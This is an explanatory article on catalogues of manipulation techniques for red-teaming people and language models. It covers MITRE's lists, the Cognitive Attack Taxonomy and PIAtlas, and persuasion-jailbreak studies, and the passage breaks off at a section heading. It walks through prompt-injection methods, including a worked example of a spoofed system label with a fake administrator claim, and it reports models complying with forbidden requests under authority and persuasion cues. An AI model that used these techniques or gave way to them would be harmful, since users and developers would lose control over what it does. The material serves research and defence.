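# Taxonomies of manipulation techniques for red-teaming AI systems and people

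## What these catalogues are and where they came from

A catalogue, or taxonomy, of manipulation techniques is an organised list of ways to talk a person or an AI system into doing something they should not do. Each entry has a name and a definition, and the list includes rules for telling entries apart. Organisations use these lists to plan authorised attacks on their own staff, for instance to see who would give away a password. AI researchers use them to look for weaknesses in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

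The false claim of authority is a typical entry, and it works on both people and AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes the human version in *CAPEC-421*, part of its published list of attack patterns. A caller claims to be the head of IT, mentions a technical fault and asks an employee for their login details. For the AI version, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user, which it usually declines to do. When the user falsely said that a person with no knowledge of AI had promised the model would help, it complied in 32% of 1,000 conversations. When the user falsely attributed the promise to a world-famous AI developer, it complied in 72% of another 1,000. Meincke and colleagues now call that study preliminary, and newer models give way less. In *Persuading Large Language Models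 to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models with requests about regulated drugs instead of insults, and authority cues raised compliance from 25% to 35%.

### Manipulation, persuasion and social engineering

Good advice also changes what an employee does, so the trouble with the caller's method lies in how it does so. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts influence by how it works. Coercion openly uses incentives that nobody could resist, such as a threat of violence. Persuasion is influence that the target could, at least in theory, resist. It divides into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information,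 in ways likely to degrade the person's decisions. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also work without deception, as when someone plays on a person's guilt to get a favour but says nothing false.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, draw a sharper distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. They treat coercion, which forcibly narrows someone's options, and nudging, which rearranges how the options appear, as separate categories. On their account, the process of manipulation harms a person whether or not it works, and the outcome is also harmful if the person ends up believing or doing something against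 their own interest. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, so a claim of authority is not manipulative in itself. An employee who follows the real head of IT's instructions during a real outage is using a sensible shortcut, which the caller exploits by lying. Few cases are this clear, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client's body. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Many accounts require it, but Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples.

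The word "manipulation" fits a language model only loosely. The definitions are written for someone who deliberates and whose autonomy deserves respect, but a tester can measure whether a model obeys without settling whether it meets that description. Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman" because, in their view, they lack subjective experience yet respond to social cues much as people do. They do not know exactly why, but their best guess is training. Models learn from human writing in which people defer to experts and return favours, and human raters then reward them for being agreeable. Other attacks on models, such as meaningless strings of characters found by an optimisation program, have no obvious human counterpart. In this field, manipulating a model therefore means using text to get it to break its instructions, with no claim that it has an inner life. The Cognitive Attack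 Taxonomy lists human and artificial targets together by counting all information processing as cognition, with or without awareness.

In security, social engineering means getting a target to disclose something or to act by exploiting trust, pressure or habit rather than a software flaw. Fraudsters and spies practised it for centuries. It became a computer-security problem as networks spread in the 1990s and 2000s, according to IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*. Official definitions vary in breadth. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives a narrow sense, tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, and a wider one that includes unauthorised access and fraud. In all of these definitions, the victim is human. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) extends the idea to cases where one AI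 agent uses cues of credibility, authority or obligation to mislead a second agent into departing from what its user authorised.

### Red-teaming people and models

Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system or organisation to find its weaknesses. NIST's *red team* entry describes a group that imitates a potential adversary to improve the defence. The target may be the organisation's staff. US federal security control CA-8(2), as ATO Pathways reproduces it, includes social engineering by email, by telephone, in conversation and by looking over someone's shoulder. When the target is a model, testers send it text, often in thousands of conversations, and a person or a second model judges whether each reply was unacceptable. In the insult study, a second model judged the replies after the researchers had checked a sample by hand.

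Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different things, though a single attack can be both. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection is a method in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions the model has from its user or developer, because the model fails to separate instructions it should trust from text it should only read. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, for example, is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the rule against it came from the shop and not from safety training. A jailbreak happens without prompt injection when someone coaxes forbidden content out of a bare model, which has no developer's instructions to override.

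Injection is direct when the attacker types the text in as the user, and indirect when the text sits in an email or web page that the model reads for someone else. Both kinds can use false authority. Damianakis and Psounis catalogue attacks that include a message from a supposed boss who wants a password, and planted text that poses as the model's own user. Developers try to counter this by ranking the channels through which text arrives, so that a web page never outranks the user, however official it sounds, but an injection succeeds when that ranking fails.

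Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. Some instead count the test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two figures can differ widely. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of distinct submissions to two public prompt-injection competitions achieved their objective. At that rate, an attacker who made fifty independent attempts on one target would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

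A rate also means little without its baseline (72% with the famous developer, 32% with the unknown one), and it applies only to one combination of wording, request and model. When Meincke and colleagues kept the developer's promise but replaced the insult with a question about making lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, compliance was 5% with the unknown developer and 95% with the famous one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on rates that measure different things or measure them badly.

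### From psychology and from network defence

Catalogues of manipulation come from two sources. The older is the psychology of compliance, which studies why people agree to requests. Its best-known product is a set of principles from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini, who also co-wrote both studies that tested persuasion on models. *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Cialdini's company, Influence at Work, describes the principles as shortcuts that people use when they cannot weigh all the information. Cialdini first listed six principles and later added a seventh, unity.

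| Principle | Why people say yes | MITRE's matching attack pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They follow the lead of credible experts and officials | CAPEC-421 |
| Commitment, or consistency | They try to act in line with what they have already said or done | CAPEC-422 |
| Liking | They would rather agree with people they like | CAPEC-423 |
| Reciprocity | They feel obliged to return a gift or favour | CAPEC-418 |
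| Scarcity | They value a thing more when it is rare or running out | CAPEC-420 |
| Social proof | They judge how to behave by watching comparable others | CAPEC-424 |
| Unity | They favour people who share an identity with them | none |

Most of the evidence behind the principles comes from ordinary life. In one set of studies that Influence at Work cites, homeowners were four times as likely to accept an ugly road-safety billboard on their lawn if they had agreed ten days earlier to put a small card in their window. In another, waiters who left one mint with the bill raised their tips by about 3%, and those who left two raised them by 14%. Influence at Work teaches persuasion, so it has reason to pick striking cases. Meincke and colleagues estimate that the effects they measured on GPT-4o mini were about ten times larger than those typical of social-science experiments, so the usual effect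 on people is modest. Nothing in these examples is dishonest. A physiotherapist who hangs a real diploma on the wall is also using authority, so a list of persuasion principles becomes a list of manipulation techniques only if it also describes how they can be misused.

The second ancestor of these catalogues is network defenders' practice of recording what attackers do. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment on a live part of its corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed the same list of intruders' behaviour to tell whether detection was improving. That list became ATT&CK. Richard Struse of the security firm Tidal Cyber says in a MITRE release that security teams around the world now use it as a reference. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version to September 2013 and the public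 release, with 96 techniques, to May 2015. The October 2026 release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its section on company systems alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

ATT&CK sorts behaviour by tactic, technique and procedure. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, a technique is how the attacker pursues it, and a procedure is the specific way an attacker has carried out the technique. In the call from the false head of IT, the technique is Social Engineering, which MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) files under the tactic of stealth because such attacks leave few technical traces. The sub-technique is Impersonation, which MITRE's *Impersonation* entry defines as posing as a trusted person or organisation to get a target to act. If investigators had recorded a particular criminal group making that call to a particular help desk, the record would be a procedure.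 ATT&CK has had a technique entry named Social Engineering only since April 2026. ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, has its own *Impersonation* entry in almost the same words, and the target there may also be a person, one with access to the repositories of models and software that AI developers rely on.

The psychology had reached MITRE much earlier. In June 2014 its staff added a group of six entries to CAPEC, the list of attack patterns, and these match Cialdini's original six principles one for one. The parent entry, MITRE's *CAPEC-417*, cites a practitioners' website and a 2010 handbook on "human hacking" but doesn't mention Cialdini, so the ideas probably came through people who tested companies for a living.

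### What a catalogue adds to a list of tricks

A catalogue with shared names lets red teams compare their results, which is hard to do with a loose list of tricks that have fooled someone before. In prompt injection research, Damianakis and Psounis, whose own catalogue is called PIAtlas, surveyed more than twenty public datasets of attacks and found that none used a standard set of categories. Some of the field's schemes sort attacks by the channel that carries the text and others by what the attacker wants, so results on different datasets are hard to compare. Shared names also let a buyer compare two security products against the same entries, a use that Strom and colleagues recommend for ATT&CK.

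Labelling every attack from the same list makes it easier to see which techniques nobody has tested. Damianakis and Psounis relabelled attacks from thirteen benchmarks and one competition in a single vocabulary, and found that widely used benchmarks cover only some of the techniques. The competitors, who faced a live defence, preferred methods that appear rarely in the benchmarks. Collecting more examples at random would probably not have revealed this. A tester can try every technique on a list of a few dozen, but not every possible message. Models read text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ messages of fifty tokens.

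One test of an entry is not enough. Strom and colleagues warn against reading ATT&CK as a checklist, because one technique can have many procedures, some of which no defender has seen yet. Similarly, a model that resists an appeal to a famous developer's authority may still comply when the appeal is to a supposed boss.

A catalogue is dual-use, meaning that it helps attackers as well as defenders. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy defends publication by arguing that people intent on harm will learn the techniques anyway, while the public may benefit from being forewarned. Whether that argument holds depends on how much a given publication adds to what attackers can already do, and on whether it helps defenders more.

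## How a catalogue is built

Two recent catalogues show the main choices, because their makers worked in opposite directions. Matthew Canham, a former FBI agent who founded the non-profit Cognitive Security Institute, built the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy by collecting known tricks and writing an entry for each. Damianakis and Psounis started PIAtlas with a question about how a language model handles text, derived six classes from the answer, and then sorted attacks into them. Both projects went through roughly the same steps, from gathering cases to revising the finished list, and each step can go wrong in a different way.

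### Collecting cases

Canham's Cognitive Attack Taxonomy had over 350 entries on attacks against people, other animals and AI systems when Canham released it at a conference talk, according to the talk's page, BSides Las Vegas' *Hacking Things That Think* (2024). Separate frameworks already existed for disinformation, social engineering and attacks on AI, but Canham knew of none that covered attacks on thinking systems in general. The taxonomy's index, *All pages*, lists mental biases such as anchoring alongside romance scams, interrogation methods, software tools and prompt injection.

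A collector also needs a way of knowing when to stop. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) built a catalogue of attacks on language models by interviewing 28 people who made such attacks, in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The interviewees included security researchers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers approached the most active online posters first, asked each of them for further names, and stopped when new interviews hardly changed the categories, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. Saturation is good evidence that this small online scene had little left to add, but it is weak evidence about methods that nobody in the scene used.

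Damianakis and Psounis collected attack texts instead of testimony. They merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections and removed exact duplicates, which cut the total from 868,374 records to 444,498. They accepted only datasets under the MIT licence, which allows redistribution, so anyone can check the merged collection. This restriction skews the sample towards English and email assistants. It also excludes some of the largest collections, which remain private, including over 40 million attempts at Gandalf, a prompt-injection game run by the security firm Lakera.

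### Choosing what to classify by

The same attack can go under several headings. Suppose a web page contains encoded instructions that make an AI assistant leak a user's files, and a program found the wording by trial and error. An analyst could file this attack by its channel (a web page), its goal (theft), the search method that produced it (trial and error), or its wording (encoded text). If a catalogue mixes these headings in one list, the attack has four correct places, and two careful people may count it differently.

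Earlier schemes use widely different criteria. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 schemes and found that 709, nearly half, described something other than the wording. NIST's scheme, for example, sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, sorts prompt injections largely by how the text arrives. Another scheme follows the seven stages of a malware campaign, and one by Zeng and colleagues consists of forty persuasion techniques. Schemes based on wording also divide it differently. The organisers of HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, listed 29 techniques, while another team put most hand-written attacks into a single category called "manual template".

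Sorting attacks by channel or goal is useful to a company that has just lost data and wants to know how the attacker got in and what was taken, but a tester usually has only the text. Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025), in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, written for the security firm HiddenLayer, separate the attacker's objectives from the rest of their scheme because a prompt rarely reveals why someone wrote it. Their main hierarchy runs from individual prompts to techniques and then to tactics, which group similar techniques. For instance, the tactic of context manipulation includes the techniques of faking a tool's output and faking an earlier conversation. Parker and colleagues accept that categories will overlap. Damianakis and Psounis object that the scheme still mixes in how the text is delivered.

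PIAtlas classifies attacks only by how the text is built to get the model to comply. To find the classes, Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text could change. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text, and they define one class for each part.

| Decision | What the attacker changes | Class | Techniques |
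|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | How legible it is | Obfuscation | 8, including encoding and switching language |
| Attributing it to a source | Where it seems to come from | Structural spoofing | 5, including fabricated dialogue |
| Recognising an instruction and ranking it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | 7, including override |
| Weighing the reasons to comply | The reasons given | Social engineering | 7, including claims of authority |
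| Judging the request in its situation | The supposed world or role | Scenario framing | 4, including personas |
| Choosing the form of the response | What the reply may look like | Output coercion | 3, including a ban on refusing |

The six decisions are a simplified picture of how models behave, and Damianakis and Psounis do not claim that a model works through six steps internally. They based the classes partly on facts about how developers train and prompt models and how models imitate human writing, and partly on attacks from the literature and their own collection. Since they had seen many cases before they settled on six, their method differs from Canham's only in degree.

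Their choice does have a practical advantage, because attacks in one class tend to call for the same kind of defence. A developer can counter structural spoofing by marking off untrusted text so that it cannot pass for part of the system's own messages. That does nothing against a plain sentence in which the writer claims to be the boss, where it is better to check the writer's identity by some means outside the text.

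### Defining an entry

In the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, Canham classifies each entry by its role in an attack, as a vulnerability, an exploit, or a technique (a category that also includes tactics, tools and procedures). A vulnerability is a feature of the target that someone could misuse, an exploit is the mechanism for misusing it, and a technique is a way to trigger that mechanism. The guide to the taxonomy compares the three to a threaded hole, the bolt that fits it and the wrench that turns the bolt.

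One example is people's habit of returning favours. The need to reciprocate is the vulnerability, and making someone feel indebted is the exploit. One technique is to give a gift. Another is door-in-the-face, in which the attacker makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and follows it with a smaller one that looks like a concession. Canham concedes that "vulnerability" is a misleading word for such a feature, and does not regard the need to reciprocate as a defect, since no society could work without it.

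The triple helps an analyst check whether a given target has the vulnerability. Young people can hear high-pitched sounds that older adults can't. A device called the Mosquito exploits this by playing an unpleasant whine that drives teenagers away from a place without disturbing older adults. Teenagers used the same difference to make a ringtone that their teachers couldn't hear. Similarly, a painted pattern on a stop sign may fool a car's vision software but not a human driver, while a realistic picture of a child running into the road may fool both.

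Entries follow a standard form. Each entry's identifier combines a year and a serial number, so CAT-2021-005 is the fifth entry of 2021. Other fields hold alternative names, the scale of the attack (from one attacker and one victim up to a state's campaign), a hypothetical example, a documented case and references. The mechanism field links an entry to its counterparts, so a reader who looks up a vulnerability finds the exploits that work on it. The multiplier field lists conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. For example, decision fatigue, the growing difficulty of resisting temptation after many choices, gets worse when the options are similar and eases when the person sees something personally relevant at the moment of choice.

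Analysts can join entries into an attack graph, a diagram of how one attack worked. The guide's example is a text message that claimed to come from the victim's bank and threatened to lock the account because of a negative balance. The tactic was phishing by text message, and the techniques were Account Lockout and Negative Balance. These triggered two exploits, Scarcity and Fear of Missing Out, which targeted the vulnerability Loss Aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. A bank's security team could use such a graph to look for a step it could block, for example by telling customers that it never announces a lockout by text.

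The same example also shows a weakness in the definitions. Fear of missing out is something the victim feels, so it seems to be a vulnerability, not an exploit. The guide also classifies the IKEA effect, people's tendency to overvalue things they helped to make, as the exploit behind the foot-in-the-door technique, although it too is a tendency of the target. The guide's account of the bank message leaves out the false claim to be the bank, even though the index has entries for both authority and impersonation scams. Two analysts could easily use the definitions to justify different graphs of that message.

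Anyone building a catalogue must also decide how broad each entry should be. In CAPEC, MITRE marks each attack pattern with a level of generality. In MITRE's *Meta Abstractions*, a top-level pattern describes an approach abstractly, usually without naming a technology, and covers a group of more specific patterns. Without such levels, a broad entry appears at the same level as its own special cases. Canham's index, for example, has phishing, spear phishing (aimed at a chosen person) and phishing by text message as separate items in one alphabetical list.

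PIAtlas has three levels, with 131 sub-techniques below the 34 techniques, and stricter conditions for entry. To count as a technique, a construction must be visible in the attacker's text and must change the part of the text that its class covers without altering the request or the delivery. It must also act on the model, not merely on a human reader or a separate filter, and no existing technique may cover it. PIAtlas divides each class by a single criterion. For example, it divides social engineering by persuasion principle and output coercion by the part of the reply that the attacker constrains. Door-in-the-face involves three linked entries in Canham's taxonomy. In PIAtlas, it is one variety of reciprocity, a sub-technique of argument and obligation. This narrower entry makes the trick easier to spot in a text but does not explain why it works on people.

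### Settling borderline cases

Most attacks use more than one technique, so giving each attack a single class would discard much of its content. Damianakis and Psounis instead label spans. A span is the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts, and they assign each attack the class of every span in it. They compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table although most substances combine several elements.

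An annotator applies the six tests in a fixed order. Decoding comes first because the other tests require readable text. Structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering follow. Instruction manipulation comes last because every injection contains some instruction and so passes that test.

Damianakis and Psounis illustrate all their techniques with one harmless stand-in request. An email assistant is summarising a user's inbox when it encounters text asking it to send the meeting notes to an outside address. Suppose the text begins with a label imitating the system's own messages. The writer then claims to be the system administrator, makes the request, and orders the assistant to open its reply with words of agreement. An annotator would classify this text as follows.

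1. Nothing is encoded or disguised, so obfuscation does not apply.
2. The label imitates a trusted part of the conversation, which is structural spoofing.
3. The order about how to open the reply is output coercion.
4. The text gives the model no new role and describes no imaginary world, so scenario framing does not apply.
5. The administrator claim is a reason to comply, given in ordinary prose, which is social engineering.
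6. The request is an instruction, so instruction manipulation applies as it always does.

The text therefore carries four classes. If the sentence were removed and the label alone conveyed the administrator's authority, social engineering would no longer apply, because authority shown through format counts as spoofing. If the sentence told the model that it was now the administrator, the class would be scenario framing, because claiming a role and assigning one to the model change different parts of the text. Encoding the whole message would add obfuscation, but setting it in white type on a white background would add no class, because the model would still receive ordinary text and the hiding counts as delivery.

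Further rules separate other pairs of classes that annotators might confuse. Marking an instruction as important is instruction manipulation, whereas inventing a real-world deadline is social engineering. An argument against refusing is social engineering, whereas a flat ban on refusing is output coercion. Most of these rules apply the principle that the class depends on which part of the text the words change, so annotators can usually classify cases that no rule covers.

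Inie and colleagues arranged 35 techniques under 12 strategies without writing such rules. Their total counts stop sequences (markers that suggest the user's input has ended) twice, once as a kind of code and once as a kind of prompt injection. They also filed claims of authority under role-playing, whereas PIAtlas would separate the two. Another of their strategies consists of asking again, starting a fresh conversation or changing the model's randomness setting. PIAtlas would leave these out as search methods because an attacker does them between messages. Someone comparing the two catalogues would have to reread the attacks, not just match the names.

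### Grading the evidence

Canham's rule is to support every entry with research or real-world observation as far as practicable. Each entry also has one of five maturity grades.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Theoretical | The attack is feasible, but nobody has demonstrated it or seen it used |
| Proof-of-concept | Researchers have reported it, but nobody has recorded it outside research |
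| Observed in the wild | Someone has reported it outside a controlled setting, usually in a crime |
| In common use | Criminals and other attackers commonly use it |
| Well-established | It is in common use, and good documentation shows that it is effective |

A catalogue that admitted only proven attacks would warn defenders late, and labelling the speculative entries helps readers. But the scale combines how well people have tested a technique with how widely attackers use it. Meincke and colleagues measured the effect of authority on language models in thousands of controlled conversations. If nobody had recorded a real attack of that kind, their finding would stay at the second grade, below a scam that is common but seldom works. Separate fields for prevalence and measured effect would avoid the problem.

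The taxonomy also does not always follow its own rule. The guide cites ChatGPT as its authority for assigning AI to a layer of the system. The index contains a page called "TEST" and pairs of near-identical titles, such as "High Openess" and "High Openness", or "Training Data Poisoning" and "Training Data Poisoning Attack". Some of these may be redirects, but they make 350 an unreliable count of the distinct attacks the taxonomy describes.

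PIAtlas does not grade techniques by maturity. It requires each sub-technique to appear in at least one public source, dataset or disclosed incident, which shows that somebody tried it but not that it worked. This distinction matters because most competition submissions failed.

How often a technique appears in a dataset is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. Damianakis and Psounis took 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks and found that 99.2% used instruction manipulation and 5.4% used obfuscation. They warn that such shares reflect what the makers of the datasets chose to generate. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of the templates by combining five standard wordings with 400 tool names, and none of those 2,000 used obfuscation. Without that benchmark, the share using obfuscation would rise to about 9%.

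Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen real incidents that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All of them involved instruction manipulation, and none used more than three classes. Many used plain wording but delivered it cleverly, such as in text hidden in a comment that human reviewers never saw. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out delivery, so a defender who relied on it alone would miss much of what made those attacks succeed. Thirteen incidents, most of them in systems connected to other tools, are too few to rank the classes by danger.

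### Testing whether labellers agree

If two people label the same attack differently, statistics about the labels depend partly on who labelled the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 attacks and quote the words that justified each label. To check its labels, the first author labelled 300 of the attacks by hand without seeing the model's answers.

They compared the two sets of labels with a measure called the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the human had also given, and recall is the share of the human's labels that the model found. For classes, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.99. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

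F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.96 × 0.99 ÷ (0.96 + 0.99) ≈ 0.97

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A labeller who put every attack in every class would have perfect recall but a low F1, because many of the labels would be wrong. For techniques, precision was 0.90 and recall 0.94, which gives an F1 of 0.92.

The class score is still about 0.96 when recalculated from the published counts without instruction manipulation, which is easy to get right because it fits practically every injection, and which accounts for 294 of the human's 776 class labels. The agreement therefore extends to the harder classes. Agreement on whole attacks is lower. The model and the human chose exactly the same classes for 87% of the attacks, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. An attack often has three or more techniques, and one mismatch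 makes the whole attack count as a disagreement. Most of the errors were extra labels. After correcting for them, Damianakis and Psounis cut their estimate of how many attacks in one competition used social engineering from 66.6% to 59.3%.

These figures show that the model applied the rules much as their author does. It is still unknown whether other people would do the same, because the only human annotator had helped to write the rules. Someone who already knows what a definition is supposed to mean may not notice that it is vague. The model also worked from instructions written by the same team. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that they cannot report agreement between humans, though they call the remaining uncertainty minor. They also ran the model twice on 64 attacks and got an F1 of 0.97 for techniques, but the model could have made the same mistakes both times.

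Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026), in *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, did have two human raters. They collected jailbreak prompts from sites such as Reddit and GitHub, and each of them independently sorted the prompts into six categories. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

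A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Onitiju and Vakilinia obtained 0.89, which is high. If the six categories had been equally common, the raters would have agreed on one prompt in six by chance, and a kappa of 0.89 would mean that they agreed on about 91% of prompts. Correcting for chance matters most when one category dominates. In the PIAtlas check, the human and the model agreed about instruction manipulation on 99.7% of attacks, but kappa was only 0.92, because two labellers who both nearly always say yes will agree on most attacks by chance.

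Onitiju and Vakilinia's categories mix different kinds of thing. Obfuscation and social engineering are ways of wording an attack, whereas data exfiltration, the extraction of confidential information, is a goal. An encoded request for confidential data fits obfuscation and data exfiltration equally well. Two raters can still agree every time if they share a habit, such as always choosing the goal. The two raters here had devised the categories, so they probably share such habits. High agreement shows that people can apply a scheme consistently, which they can do even when it is badly designed.

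Inie and colleagues reported no agreement statistic. Two of them tagged the first three interviews together, a third joined for the next rounds, and they discussed their differences. The first author then tagged the last thirteen interviews alone. The team condensed the resulting 265 overlapping tags into the final table over several readings. They mostly avoided counting how many interviewees used each technique because, they reasoned, a method used by one person is still a method. That is reasonable when the aim is to discover which techniques exist, but it gives a red team no guidance about which of the 35 to try first.

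No one outside the author team labeled anything in any of the three studies. A stronger test would be to give the written rules to several outsiders and compare the labels they assign. This would take little work for PIAtlas because Damianakis and Psounis have published their rules and all of their labels.

They also ran a check that needs no second annotator, testing whether attacks built in the same way would group together when software sorted them without the labels. A language model converted each template into a list of numbers, with an instruction to represent the rhetorical strategy and ignore the topic, and a standard program grouped similar lists. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40. The labels therefore correspond to something in the text. But templates with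 identical techniques from different benchmarks almost never fell into the same group, so each benchmark's style affected the grouping more than the techniques did.

### Revising the list

Attack techniques go out of date quickly. Inie and colleagues noted that developers keep updating models against known attacks, and that a specific technique usually stops working sooner than the broader strategy behind it. A catalogue that lists both can replace outdated techniques and keep the strategies. Canham's taxonomy allows this in principle, with three fixed categories and room for more subcategories. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis never reuse the code of a deleted entry, so labels in old datasets keep their meaning.

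Changing a class is a bigger step, and PIAtlas sets conditions for it. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it must not be expressible as a technique of an existing class. It must also appear in at least three independent public sources and require its own kind of defence. Two classes merge if models are found to handle both parts of the text in a single decision, or if one class can absorb all of the other's techniques without changing how they work. Damianakis and Psounis accept that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably form one class, but the catalogue would then no longer separate attacks that argue for compliance from attacks that alter the model's supposed circumstances.

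Damianakis and Psounis have so far found no need for a seventh class. The 779 earlier categories that concern wording all fitted into at least one of the six. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did the sorting themselves and could place an awkward category outside the taxonomy. Instruction manipulation also accepts any text that contains an instruction, so every prompt injection fits into at least that class. A missing seventh mechanism would show up only if someone noticed that an attack filed there was succeeding for some other reason.

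Canham's project is revising its framework more drastically. The first version extended a standard seven-layer model of computer networking. It put AI at layer seven, where applications run, and added layers for individual people, organisations and the law. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *CATv.2.0*, a 2026 draft, has four layers, and each applies to people, AI systems and organisations.

| Layer | What the attack exploits | Example with a human target | Example with an AI target |
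|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The physical basis of thinking | Flashing images sent to people with epilepsy | Lowering a chip's voltage to cause errors in arithmetic |
| Cognitive | How the target processes information | Making threats so rare that a guard stops noticing them | Poisoning the training data |
| Network | Trust between parties | Posing as a chief executive | Claiming an administrator's status |
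| Policy | Formal rules | Burying an office in legal requests | Setting one of a model's rules against another |

The new layers no longer place AI systems below the human level, and the draft gives a clear rule for at least one boundary. Wearing Hawaiian shirts on Fridays belongs to the network layer if it is a staff custom and to the policy layer if the company orders it. Other boundaries remain unclear. The draft files jailbreaking under policy and a false claim of administrator status under network, so an attack that uses the false claim to jailbreak a model belongs in both.

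## Whether persuasion techniques for people work on language models

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy lists attacks on people and on AI systems under the same headings. Shared headings save work only if a technique that sways people also tends to sway models. The usual argument that it does is that models pick up human weaknesses from the human writing they learn from. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *PrompTrend* that models trained to be helpful "inherit human-like susceptibility to social engineering". Experiments partly support this. Social cues change what models agree to do, but the size of the effect differs greatly between models, and one of the best-studied techniques for persuading people makes some models less likely to comply.

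### Forty techniques and up to 400 attempts

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is an early large test. It compiles 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, sociology, communication and marketing. Each entry has a name, a definition and an example of using the technique to persuade a smoker to quit. The list ranges from logical appeal and expert endorsement to threats and false promises.

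They then trained a copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rewrite any forbidden request in the style of a chosen technique. For the first experiment, they had GPT-4 write three requests for each of the 14 categories of misuse in OpenAI's policies. They made 20 rewrites of each request with each technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but not all of the rewrites. Logical appeal and endorsement by an authority did best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did poorly. No technique was best in every category. Logical appeal worked well for unlicensed legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals did the opposite.

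The headline figure comes from a second experiment, with 50 harmful requests and five models. Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriting model on prompts that had already succeeded, then tried one technique after another until a request went through. Within ten trials they succeeded on 92% of the requests with GPT-4 and with Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and on 94% with GPT-3.5. But a trial was a pass through all 40 techniques, so ten trials allowed up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance p of success, then:

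1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.92, so p ≈ 0.006

A method that failed more than 99 times in 100 could therefore reach a 92% success rate. The real attempts were not independent, and some requests were much harder than others. After three trials, GPT-4 had complied with 44 of the 50 requests. If all the requests had been equally hard, ten trials would have succeeded on nearly all of them (1 − 0.12^(10/3) ≈ 99.9%). But the last seven trials, with up to 280 further prompts per request, added only two. On Llama-2 those trials added more, raising the count from 34 to 46.

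The 92% therefore measures how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, not how persuasive a typical message is. It also has no good human equivalent, because Zeng and colleagues opened a new conversation for each technique, so the model had no record of the earlier attempts. An employee who has turned down thirty callers will probably be suspicious of the next one.

Two of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, complied with none of the 50 requests in three trials. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because Anthropic used feedback from an AI system in training. An independent benchmark, *HarmBench* (2024), used only their five best techniques and found much lower compliance rates on requests involving copyrighted material. GPT-4 complied 14.5% of the time, compared with 10.0% when asked directly, and the smallest Llama-2 model complied 3.5% of the time,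 compared with 0%. These results do not contradict the 92%, because the requests and the number of attempts differ, but they show how much that figure depends on the set-up.

### Matched conversations

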